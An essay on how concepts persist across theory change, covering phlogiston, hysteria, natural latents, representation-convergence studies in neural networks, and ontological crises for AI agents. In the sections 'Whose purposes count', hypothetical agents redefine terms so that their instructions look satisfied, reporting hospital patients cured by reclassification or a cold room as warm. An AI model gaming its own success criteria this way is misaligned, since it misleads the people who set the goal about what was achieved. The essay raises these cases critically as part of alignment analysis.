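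Newton's force needs the same treatment. We can keep it as a measure of how falling bodies accelerate relative to the ground, but we have to drop the claim that it acts on them however we describe their motion. Robertson and Wilson accept that reinterpreting a theory may mean dropping some of its properties. Saatsi is right that Newton's concept does not survive whole, but that is a reason to revise it, and Robertson and Wilson can agree without giving up their test.

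### Whose questions count

People choose which questions to ask, so a test based on explanation may seem to make existence depend on their interests. *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) raises a version of this worry using pictures, some clearer than others, of a large checkerboard made of small squares. Under Dennett's criterion, whether we accept the checkerboard as real depends on how much error we tolerate. A fundamental theory allows no error, so it would leave the checkerboard out. *Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function* (2015) objects that the concept of a pattern is unclear and seems to concern what observers can know.

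Dennett accepts part of this. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks that in some such cases nothing further settles whose pattern is the real one. Robertson and Wilson count only questions about phenomena of scientific interest, so their test still depends on interests.

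However, interests only determine which question someone asks. Many people will never care where a glider will be in 40 ticks, but anyone who does can work it out from the glider's position, shape and direction. Dennett likewise holds that a pattern exists whether or not anyone finds the shorter description. The worry matters most to a philosopher who wants a single list of everything that exists. An agent's goal determines which questions it needs to answer. In the sickroom, the question was whether the patient could breathe, and the concept of oxygen is the best one for answering it.

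### What a more powerful agent would still need

Computing power is a more serious problem for the view. Robertson and Wilson take no position on what makes one explanation better than another, and they allow ease of calculation to count. If nothing else counted, an agent would have less use for high-level concepts each time it got a faster computer. It might drop the concept "warm" because of a hardware upgrade, even if it had learned nothing new about rooms.

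There are two reasons to ignore detail. Jones ignores detail that would improve his bets, because using it takes too much work. With a better computer, he ought to switch to Brown's pattern. In other cases, the detail would not improve the prediction. In Robertson and Wilson's example, a metal tarnishes because there is oxygen in the room. The exact state of the quantum fields is a worse explanation, however fast one can calculate, because most changes to it would have left the metal just as tarnished.

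Franklin and Robertson (2024), in *Emerging into the rainforest*, make this second reason part of their test for what is real. In their account, a higher-level thing is real if it takes part in dependencies that are novel and that *screen off* lower-level details. The details matter on their own but stop mattering once one knows the higher-level facts. In terms of probability, if X is the higher-level fact, Z the details and Y the outcome,

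Pr(Y | Z) ≠ Pr(Y), but Pr(Y | X, Z) = Pr(Y | X).

Viruses pass this test, but an arbitrary object made up of one trout and one turkey does not.

For example, the thermometer's reading in the warm room depends on the velocities of the atoms that hit it. But if the room is in equilibrium and the agent knows its temperature, a list of which atoms are fast will hardly change the reading it should expect. A computer that could follow every atom would reach the same number with much more computation. Ladyman and Ross's full definition refers to what any physically possible device could compute, so it is not limited to what humans can compute. Some AI researchers use a similar condition to define *natural latents*, which they expect different agents to have in common.

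Screening off is rarely perfect. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, argues that higher-level facts can be more or less independent of physics. The temperature and pressure of the air are enough to predict the force on a window, but not the path of a speck of smoke, which jitters as individual molecules hit it. An agent with a goal about the speck would have good reason to use the finer model.

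A powerful agent could also disturb the conditions that make the details irrelevant. Suppose it sorts the atoms in a room by speed and keeps half of them at one end at 0 °C and the other half at the other end at 40 °C. The mean energy is unchanged, so T(s) still gives 20 °C, but a person at the cold end is in freezing air. One temperature for the whole room no longer screens off the detail that matters to that person. To fix this, the agent needs a separate temperature for each part of the room, though it still doesn't need to track single atoms.

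## The view that keeping a concept is partly a choice

Robertson and Wilson's test already leaves something to human interests. Other philosophers go further and hold that the evidence often permits either keeping or dropping a concept, and that the choice then depends on people's purposes. Astronomers faced a small choice of this kind when they found Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that is more massive than Pluto, and had to decide whether it was a tenth planet. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, points out that the everyday concept of a planet had no accepted definition and so didn't clearly settle the question. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition that excludes both Eris and Pluto, but one that included both would have been consistent with the same measurements.

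### Why chemists kept oxygen and dropped phlogiston

Chang thinks that chemists made a similar choice about oxygen and phlogiston without noticing. Lavoisier's concept of oxygen included his mistaken theories of heat and acidity. He thought oxygen gas was made of "oxygen base" and caloric, a supposed substance of heat, and the name "oxygen" means "acid-former". Chemists had given up both theories within about fifty years of his death, but they kept the word.

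They didn't keep it simply because it had always picked out the same thing. In Lavoisier's system, oxygen base is what remains after removing the caloric from oxygen gas, the metal from a calx, the hydrogen from water, or the "radical" (Lavoisier's name for the other part of an acid) from an acid. The descriptions that mention calxes and water still pick out oxygen. The other two don't, because caloric doesn't exist and hydrochloric acid has no "muriatic radical", although Lavoisier listed one among the elements.

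In Chang's account, laboratory operations are what lasted. Anyone can still make oxygen from mercury calx and explode it with hydrogen to make water. The operations that gave "phlogiston" its meaning also still work. Charcoal turns calxes into metals, and metals give off inflammable air in acid. Chang concludes that chemists had no better reason to drop phlogiston in the late eighteenth century than to drop oxygen in the early nineteenth.

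The operations for oxygen end with a jar of gas that a chemist can weigh and use in the next experiment, whereas the operations for phlogiston all involve a transfer of electrons, which no eighteenth-century chemist could isolate.

### Whether keeping phlogiston would have helped

To see what chemists gained by keeping the concept of oxygen, Chang imagines that they had replaced it with "negyxo", an element defined by the same operations but without Lavoisier's theories. They might then have been slower to extend "oxidation" to reactions that don't involve oxygen. Chang isn't entirely convinced by this, and he finds it easier to say what phlogiston could have contributed.

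He thinks phlogiston could have led chemists to the idea of potential energy, since its late defenders were already asking about the heat of a fire. In 1871 the British chemist William Odling credited the phlogiston theorists with seeing that all combustible bodies share a power that they can pass to bodies that lack it.

Chang also thinks phlogiston could have led to the electron. At least 23 eighteenth-century authors connected phlogiston with electricity, partly because both could turn calxes into metals. One of them, John Elliott, proposed calling phlogiston "electron" in 1780. If the connection had survived, Chang suggests, someone might have tried to drive phlogiston out of a metal with ultraviolet light, which scientists discovered at the start of the nineteenth century. They would have found the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, decades before physicists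 did in 1887.

Hricko considers these benefits unlikely, given the identification of phlogiston with hydrogen. Someone who accepted that identification would have expected ultraviolet light to release a gas, not an electric charge. Hricko made an earlier version of the argument in *Phlogiston as a Case Study of Scientific Rationality* (2014), which also examines ways in which keeping phlogiston could have slowed science down.

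Kusch (2015) objects in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* that there was no single phlogiston theory to keep. Chang's route from phlogiston to the electron needs phlogiston to be a weightless fluid, but Cavendish and Kirwan identified it with something they could measure. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the links between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's chemistry suited his electrical research better. This counts heavily against Chang, since van Marum was as likely as anyone to follow Chang's route.

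Kusch also denies that the evidence was evenly balanced. He cites the historian Carleton Perrin's count of French authors, in which 45 had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, 24 more did so in the 1790s, and six still resisted. A count of opinions can't show that the majority was right, but Kusch argues that the chemists who accepted the system had strong reasons to do so, including reasons to trust Lavoisier's measurements of weight over Priestley's.

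Those reasons concern what a calx contains, not whether chemists had to give up the word "phlogiston". A chemist could have accepted all of Lavoisier's weights and gone on using the word as a name for hydrogen. Hricko concludes that either keeping the word or dropping it was rational. That seems right, provided that chemists who kept the word gave up Stahl's claim that a calx is what remains when a metal loses something.

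### Hysteria and the phlogiston model

Philosophers and scientists who want to get rid of a concept often compare it to phlogiston. They have said this of the self, mental illness and human races, among other things. Ludwig breaks the comparison down into four claims about the thing in question, x:

1. An older theory says that x exists, a newer one says that it doesn't, and x can't be identified with anything in the newer theory.
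2. The newer theory is better justified.
3. The older theory was wrong about x, and the word for x refers to nothing.
4. The older theory was elaborate, and x seemed to explain something.

The fourth claim excludes simple mistakes such as Sandy Island, which James Cook charted in 1774 and which stayed on some maps until an expedition confirmed in 2012 that it wasn't there. No elaborate theory depended on the island.

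Ludwig's counterexample is hysteria, which fits every part of the model except the third. In the late nineteenth century the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot made it one of the most prominent diagnoses in medicine. He attributed it to a defect of the nervous system and described more and more varieties, including hysterical tics, fevers and anorexia. Doctors then gradually stopped using the term. Hysteria took up 3.7 per cent of the text in neurology textbooks between 1877 and 1900, but 0.5 per cent between 1950 and 2005.

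Psychiatrists replaced hysteria with narrower diagnoses, although patients still had many of the same symptoms. For example, *somatoform disorder* covered bodily symptoms without an adequate physical explanation, and *conversion disorder* covered symptoms such as a paralysis that matches no known neurological disease.

Ludwig denies that hysteria survived under these new names. Identity is transitive, so if hysteria were identical to both somatoform disorder and conversion disorder, those two would be the same disorder, and they are not. Hysteria was also not the whole set of its successors. That set would have to include some forms of epilepsy, schizophrenia and advanced syphilis of the nervous system, and nineteenth-century psychiatrists did not use "hysteria" to mean a collection of disorders with such different causes and outcomes.

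Doctors had used the word "hysteria" for real symptoms, so it did refer to something. Ludwig thinks they dropped it because narrower diagnoses let them better predict how patients would respond to treatment. The word also had a history of discriminatory use as a "female disorder", which is a good reason to stop using it but not evidence that it refers to nothing.

The argument from transitivity is also a problem for Chang. Phlogiston can't be identical to hydrogen, electrons and chemical energy, since these are three different things. Anyone who kept the word would eventually have had to choose between them or split the concept. Chang could reply that a vague word was useful in 1800 because it kept open a question about energy that Lavoisier's followers had stopped asking.

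Ludwig doesn't think most cases are purely a matter of evidence or purely a matter of choice. Charcot was wrong about what causes hysteria, while Franz Joseph Gall, who founded phrenology and claimed to read people's characters from their skulls, was right that different parts of the brain do different work. But Gall's practice depended more on his mistakes than Charcot's did. Measuring skulls is pointless if the brain's "organs" don't shape them, whereas Charcot could describe and classify symptoms without knowing their cause. Asking how much of a practice depends on a principle is a better way to decide whether that principle is central to a theory than Paul Churchland's test.

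Ludwig uses the debate about race to show that keeping a concept can depend on choice as well as evidence. In 1962 the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky and the anthropologist Frank Livingstone agreed that human populations differ in how common certain genes are and have no sharp boundaries. Dobzhansky was willing to call such populations races. Livingstone objected that the people of two Sardinian towns fifty kilometres apart would then count as different races. More genetic data could not have settled their disagreement. Once someone has defined "race", scientists can investigate whether races exist in that sense, but Ludwig holds that the choice of definition is partly normative. He thinks scientists may legitimately consider a definition's effects on education and medical practice.

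### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap turned this kind of choice into a method he called *explication*, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most uses. It should also be exact, fruitful (above all, useful for stating general laws) and as simple as the other requirements allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses that these requirements are all matters of degree and that there is no single correct replacement.

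Carnap's example was replacing "warmer", as judged by touch, with "higher in temperature". Things that feel warmer usually do have a higher temperature, a thermometer makes the comparison exact, and temperature appears in simple laws such as the gas law. A replacement can be less similar to the old concept if it is more fruitful. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish because the narrower concept served their research better, although the ordinary word "fish" had included whales.

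Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that this method changes the subject instead of solving philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. If an object feels warm to one person and cold to another, we may wonder whether it is really warm, and a thermometer reading doesn't remove the puzzle. Pinder interprets Strawson as arguing that we use everyday concepts in kitchens, law courts and novels for many purposes that scientific concepts don't serve, so scientific concepts can't simply replace them.

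Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and that we lose nothing if such a problem disappears when we state it exactly. That may be true of some philosophical puzzles, but being cold is still a problem after we have described it exactly.

Suppose the air in the warm room is 22 °C and the walls are 14 °C. An agent that has replaced "warm" with "air at 20 °C or more" will leave the heater off, but someone sitting in the room may feel cold because the body loses heat to cold walls by radiation. Heating engineers therefore use *operative temperature*, which in nearly still air is roughly the average of the air temperature and the temperature of the surrounding surfaces. Here it is 18 °C. Air temperature is just as exact, but it is the wrong replacement for "warm" when the purpose is comfort. Carnap's method can allow for this, because it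 begins by clarifying which use of the old concept matters and permits different replacements for different uses, but it doesn't give the agent a way to determine which use the person had in mind.

### How a concept's goal can justify a new definition

*The epistemic goal of a concept*, by Brigandt, offers an account that can answer Strawson's charge of changing the subject, at least for science. Most philosophers consider what a concept refers to and which inferences people draw with it. Brigandt adds its *epistemic goal*, the kinds of inference, explanation or discovery that scientists use it to achieve. If a new definition serves this goal better than the old one, the change is rational, even if the term now refers to something different. One could then say that scientists change the subject only when they abandon the goal. Brigandt's *Natural kinds and concepts* extends the idea to philosophy,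 where the purpose for which philosophers introduced a concept determines whether an analysis of it is appropriate.

The gene is a harder case because scientists' goal in using the concept changed too. Classical geneticists used it to predict patterns of inheritance, while molecular biologists use it to explain how genes make their products. Brigandt therefore judges each change in definition by the goal scientists had just before it. If the successive definitions are D₀, D₁, D₂ and the goals at each stage are G₀, G₁, G₂, then D₁ must serve G₀ better than D₀ did, D₂ must serve G₁ better than D₁ did, and so on.

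In the 1940s and 1950s geneticists learned that genes are made of DNA and that damage to a single gene can disable a single enzyme. These discoveries served part of the classical goal, which included understanding genes as inherited units that affect the organism. Geneticists then concentrated on how genes produce their effects and judged later definitions by that narrower goal. Brigandt thinks this change of goal was itself justified, because geneticists already had an adequate account of inheritance patterns and needed to know how genes work to explain cells and development.

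When changes to a concept are judged step by step, the last definition may not serve the first goal at all. This did little harm in genetics, because population geneticists went on using the classical concept of the gene. But an agent that replaced its only goal this way could, after a series of reasonable steps, end up doing something nobody had asked for.

### Whose purposes count

If purposes help to decide which concepts to keep, someone has to say whose purposes count. Suppose a hospital in 1900 has 100 patients with hysteria and tells an agent to reduce that number. The agent works out a finer set of diagnoses, reclassifies all the patients and reports that nobody has hysteria any more. It had good reason to adopt the new diagnoses, since they help it predict what will happen to each patient. But the hospital wanted the patients to recover, and none of them has.

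The agent's own goal may be one of the purposes that count. An agent that treats patients has reason to distinguish disorders that need different drugs, even if an agent that only allocates beds can ignore the difference. This becomes dangerous when the agent also chooses the definition by which it measures its own success. In the room with cold walls, an agent that wants to satisfy its instruction with little effort will prefer to define "warm" by air temperature, because then it has nothing left to do. Physics allows that definition, but the purpose of the person who asked for a warm room rules it out.

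Brigandt's rule would protect that purpose only if the agent kept checking each new definition against G₀, the goal it started with. To do so, it has to remember how people used the original word. Chang recommends that scientists keep old concepts in use beside new ones, which can take a lot of work because each extra theory needs people to teach and develop it. An agent could store the old concept of hysteria, along with what doctors used it for, with very little effort and consult it whenever an instruction contains the word.

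## Which concepts different models of the world must share

If purposes help to decide which concepts to keep, two agents with different purposes might build accurate models of the same room that have no concepts in common. However, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, for certain concepts and under stated conditions, any model that makes the same predictions contains enough information to work out the concept's value, however differently the model describes the world.

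Their result is about *latent variables*, quantities that a model infers but does not observe directly. For example, a model may infer the temperature that explains an observed thermometer reading. Models with very different latent variables can make exactly the same predictions, so two agents may agree about all observations but disagree about what explains them.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same observations, which they divide into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of the air at two ends of a room. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions.

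The first is *mediation*. Once one knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other:

Pr(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = Pr(X₁ | Λ) Pr(X₂ | Λ).

This resembles the screening off that Franklin and Robertson require of real higher-level things. For example, early rolls of a die with unknown bias help predict later rolls only because they reveal the bias.

The second is *redundancy*. Either part is enough to determine Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

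Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets this condition if any small patch of the frame shows it.

Redundancy in this sense is too strict a requirement when there are many small observations. A single roll reveals very little about a die's bias, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls are enough to recover it almost as well as all of them. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two blocks of 500 and treating each block as one part. The case then meets the stricter condition, and the error is much smaller.

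### Why any other model must contain the variable

The main theorem assumes that Bob's model gives the same probabilities as Alice's for X₁ and X₂, and that his own latent variable, M, satisfies mediation. If Alice's Λ is natural, it is then a function of M, so Bob could calculate Λ from M even if he has never thought of Λ.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Because Bob agrees with Alice about the observations, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in his model too. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are as well. But two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary. If each could be either 0 or 1, the first would sometimes be 0 while the second was 1. So for each value of M, Λ has only one possible value.

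Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, and wants to guarantee that Bob can calculate it from any latent variable that also satisfies mediation. Bob might use X₁, which satisfies mediation trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He might also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So if both agents use natural latents over the same two parts, each can calculate the other's.

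Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let ε_med measure how far M falls short of making the two parts independent, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either part alone. Then the uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows M is at most

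ε_med + 2ε_red.

The first half of the proof does not use the assumption that Λ satisfies mediation. It requires only that Λ satisfies redundancy and that Bob's variable satisfies mediation. This matters for goals, because people often care about something simpler than a full explanation of the observations. For example, whether a room is at least 20 °C does not explain everything that its two ends have in common, but it can be determined from either end unless the temperature is very close to 20 °C. Any model that explains how the two ends are related must therefore contain the answer.

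### A coin's bias and the temperature of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are X₁ and X₂, and the coin's bias is M. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The variable Λ is the majority side in the first batch.

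The first batch determines Λ exactly, while the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. That uncertainty is small because a thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6 per cent. Given these uncertainties, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

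The translation only works in one direction, because an agent whose model contains the bias can predict the majority, but one that has recorded only "mostly heads" can't recover the bias. The majority also doesn't satisfy mediation. If the first batch had 900 heads, an agent should expect about 900 in the second, and if it had 510, about 510, even though the majority is heads in both cases.

The bias is only roughly natural, because no batch determines it exactly. Suppose an agent records the bias as one of ten equal ranges. A single batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the range, but the range leaves unexplained about 1 of the 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. With a hundred ranges, almost none of the shared information is left unexplained, but a single batch leaves more than 2 bits of uncertainty about the range. Making the variable more precise therefore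 improves mediation but weakens redundancy.

Temperature does much better because a gas has so many atoms. A cubic millimetre of argon at ordinary pressure has about 25 million billion of them, enough to determine the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. If the gas is in equilibrium, any other cubic millimetre gives the same temperature. The detailed motions in two well-separated pieces of the gas are also nearly independent given the temperature, because collisions have scrambled any other connection between them. Temperature is therefore very close to a natural latent, and an agent that tracks every atom must still have the information needed to calculate it.

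This depends on the state of the room as well as on physics. In the room with one end at 0 °C and the other at 40 °C, neither end reveals the average, so a single temperature for the whole room is not a natural latent. An earlier introduction to the idea, also called *Natural Latents*, warns that nearly all its examples have subtleties of this kind.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

Agreement about the observations is a strong assumption, because a deeper theory usually changes some predictions. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the two agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. For example, molecular theory predicts the jitter of a speck of smoke, which the old theory of gases doesn't, but both can still predict the same thermometer readings. A scientist therefore can't use the theorem to show that a concept will survive every future theory, only those that make the same predictions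 about the observations that gave the concept its role and explain those observations with variables that satisfy mediation.

The theorem also doesn't show that a translated concept was right about the world. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist estimates the phlogiston in a jar of air from how long a candle burns in one sample or how long a mouse survives in another, and the two tests always agree. The estimate satisfies redundancy, so a modern chemist whose model explains both results could calculate it, probably from the amount of oxygen, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. The translation keeps a number that was useful for predicting how long candles burn and mice survive, which is also what the householder in the sickroom needed.

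Some things people value leave too few traces to satisfy the redundancy condition. A patient given a paralysing drug may be in pain without showing it through movement or speech. If the only evidence is in one small part of the brain, the pain cannot be determined from a second, separate observation, and a model could predict everything else in the operating theatre without representing it. An agent told to prevent pain would still have good reason to represent it.

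Even where a translation exists, the theorem doesn't specify it. Temperature is one of infinitely many functions of the atoms' positions and velocities, and in a large neural network the right function might be very hard to find. The network also doesn't have to use that function in its calculations.

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* goes further than the theorem. It starts from the idea that a useful concept summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts do this and that a wide range of minds will converge on approximately the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity saves space by storing it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that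 can't rely on any single observation will tend to track it. Both reasons suggest only a tendency, and experiments are needed to show how strong it is.

### Networks that predict orbits

Planetary motion makes a good test because astronomers could describe orbits accurately before they had a theory of the forces behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

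To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it a little further on new tasks and looked at how it generalised. A network that represents an orbit by masses, relative positions and relative velocities should quickly learn any simple function of them. This one did not. After further training on the strength of the force between planet and sun, they searched for the formula that best described its answers. The true formula is

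F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

A network can predict a planet's orbit perfectly well without the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on the orbit, although the gravitational force on the planet is proportional to that mass. This might explain part of the failure, but not a law of gravity that leaves out distance.

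*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly. The best linear readout of position from the codes had an R² of 0.86, too crude for calculating distances.

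Liu and colleagues trained networks on continuous coordinates instead, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions each network received. They then tested how well a weighted sum of a network's internal values matched particular physical quantities. With two past positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the gravitational force but only about 0.9 for the size and shape of the elliptical orbit. With a hundred, it was about 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The network given two positions had learned something like Newton's description, and the one given a hundred had learned something like Kepler's. The Kepler-like network also made better predictions over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

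At first sight this is evidence against natural abstractions, since two good predictors of the same orbits came to rely on different concepts. But the theorem requires only that one description determine the other, and here it does. In units where the sun's gravitational parameter is 1, a planet at distance r with speed v has an orbit whose longest diameter is 2a, where

1/a = 2/r − v².

If r is 1 and v is 1.1, then a is about 1.27. The network that works with forces therefore has enough information to calculate the ellipse, even if no weighted sum of its internal values gives the exact answer. An agent whose goal concerned the size of an orbit could keep that goal after moving from Kepler's description to Newton's, but someone would have to find the formula.

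Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello are more worrying, because there the networks seem to have lost information. They trained a transformer to predict moves, and it nearly always chose legal ones. They then trained it further on small sets of boards, each with an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. When two sequences of moves led to the same board, the transformer gave them the same label only about 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a network with no earlier training on Othello. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same moves. A network could therefore lose information someone might care about, such as which player had more pieces, without predicting moves any worse.

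### Concepts that appear and fade during training

A network's concepts also change during training, and researchers can now track some of these changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared copies of three language models, each with about a billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. It used a *crosscoder*, which describes the internal states of several copies with a single list of features (16,384 in this study). If a feature matters in both an early copy and a late one, the concept has persisted.

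They measured how much each feature matters to a grammatical task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, by estimating the effect of switching the feature off. For one model, Pythia, they compared copies trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or pieces of text. In general, features for particular pieces of words gave way to features for more abstract grammatical categories as training increased. A feature for the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", had 53 per cent of its total effect across the three copies in the first, 33 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the last. A feature for prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect in the last copy. One for the noun "woman" had 55 per cent, then 10 per cent, then 34 per cent.

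A model may keep a concept even when the feature's effect falls. The later copy may still represent "-ans" but have a better way to choose the verb. The study also compares copies from a single training run, which are more likely to share features than two separately built models are. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits similar dictionaries across the training of models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

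Another of the models, OLMo, had nearly reached its final accuracy on the grammatical tests after 33 billion tokens, but its internal states kept changing up to 3 trillion. Anyone who had attached a goal to one of its internal features could not have told from the test scores that the feature was changing.

### Whether different networks converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data and for different tasks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. To test it, they compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image they listed the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The two lists overlapped more when the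 language model was more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the evidence came from how similarity was measured. Certain similarity scores rise when networks have more internal dimensions, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and larger networks have more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, which destroys any real connection, and counting only similarity above what shuffled captions produce.

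They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured similarity with CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when they measured the overlap between lists of neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

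Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. When they searched 15 million images instead, the average overlap between vision and language models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still had overlaps of 35 to 62 per cent in large collections. When the lists grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. So the two kinds of model agree about broad categories, but a vision model may match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches it with others of the same make.

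Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives reason to expect some of this. If X₁ is an image and X₂ its caption, only information that can be recovered from either one alone satisfies redundancy, and a short caption rarely mentions a car's pose. But longer captions did not remove the gap. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. The remaining difference seems to lie in how the models organise information, which the theorem does not address.

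Two later studies disagree about how much large-scale structure the networks share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connects all the items into one tree per model, with the shortest possible total length of links, and compares the trees. More capable models shared more links, which the paper takes as evidence of convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. The trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match.

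Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. Comparing trees therefore mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours. They also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they measured CKA at a fixed layer instead of the best one, the trend kept its direction, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

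Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical example of how two networks can learn the same relations but different distances. They consider two training methods that both bring related items together. With enough data, if D is the squared distance between two items for the first network, the second gives

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting of the training method. With t at 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. Both networks put every pair in the same order, so they agree about all neighbours, but one pair is no longer twice as far apart as the other by this measure. A goal that needs only to know which of two things is more like a diamond could survive this change unaltered. A goal that depends on how much more could not, unless the agent also learned the formula. The proof covers a simplified model, and several predictions of their wider theory failed on ordinary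 trained networks.

Two papers also give reasons to doubt that similarity measures detect shared concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones, across models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. Untrained networks have no learned concepts to share, so their score of 0.864 reflects how the measure works more than any convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that matching patterns don't establish that two networks represent the same thing, and suggests looking at what the networks use their representations for in tasks.

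Most of these comparisons are between networks that classify, describe or complete something. An agent's world model must also predict the effects of the agent's actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored. For an agent told to keep a room warm, the most informative test would be whether its old and new models predict the same change in temperature when the agent turns on the heater.

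## Translating a goal from an old model into a new one

Comparing the predictions of two models can also help an agent translate a goal from one to the other. In the warm room, physics gives the function T(s), which lets the agent score its new states by its old goal. De Blanc wanted a procedure that would find such a function from the two models alone.

An agent in an ontological crisis has adopted a new ontology but has no such function, so it can't plan until it has translated its goal. Other writers use the term more loosely. Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* applies it to a believer who loses faith in God. Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) gives the similar example of a Christian who stops believing but still wants to help the poor. This person has lost a reason for the goal but still knows what counts as helping the poor. Someone whose goal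 was to do God's will would have a crisis in de Blanc's sense.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc worked with *finite-state models*. Such a model has a finite list of hidden states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a next state, and that state produces an observation. Two kinds of matrix describe all this:

- For each action x, the transition matrix Tˣ has one column per state, which lists the probability of each possible next state.
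- The output matrix A also has one column per state, which lists the probability of each possible observation.

A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. The models can have different states, but they share actions and observations because the agent still has the same body.

The map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If φᵢⱼ is the probability it gives to old state i when the agent is in new state j, the new state's utility is

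u′(j) = Σᵢ u(i) φᵢⱼ.

This is the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ. The function T(s) is the special case in which each new state corresponds to exactly one old state.

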